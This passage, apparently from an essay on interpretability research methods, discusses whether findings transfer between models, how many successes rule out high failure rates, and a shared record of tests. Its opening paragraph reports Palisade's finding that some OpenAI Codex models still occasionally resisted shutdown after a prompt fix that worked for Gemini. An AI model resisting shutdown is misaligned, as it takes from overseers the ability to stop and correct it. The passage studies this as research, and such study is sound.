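Even the simple prompt change that repaired shutdown resistance in Gemini didn't fully transfer. The research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change. The method did carry over, since researchers could still test the explanation by editing the prompt, but the finding that confusion caused the behaviour may have been true only of Gemini. A taxonomy of methods depends on methods carrying over between models, which is less demanding than expecting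 facts about one model to hold for another.

A few successes are still weak evidence that a method will work in other settings. A method that works in only 37% of similar settings would succeed in three out of three about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, researchers would need 29 successes in a row, and the tested settings would have to be typical of the rest.

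Researchers are unlikely to run 29 human studies for every link, so they also need a reason to expect a result to transfer. Technical objectives can provide that reason. LIME suited the furniture task because it estimates slopes, so it should be more likely to help with other questions about slopes than with debugging in general. It should be less likely to help where a straight line fits the model badly. Researchers can test such a prediction by choosing settings where it might fail.

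Orgad and colleagues want researchers to check whether an insight holds across training runs, model designs and sizes without having to rediscover it each time. A shared record could store the results of these checks, including failures, along with who took part and which simple alternative the method had to beat. The hospital with the suspicious scanner label could then judge how closely its case resembles those already tested and whether it needs its own test.
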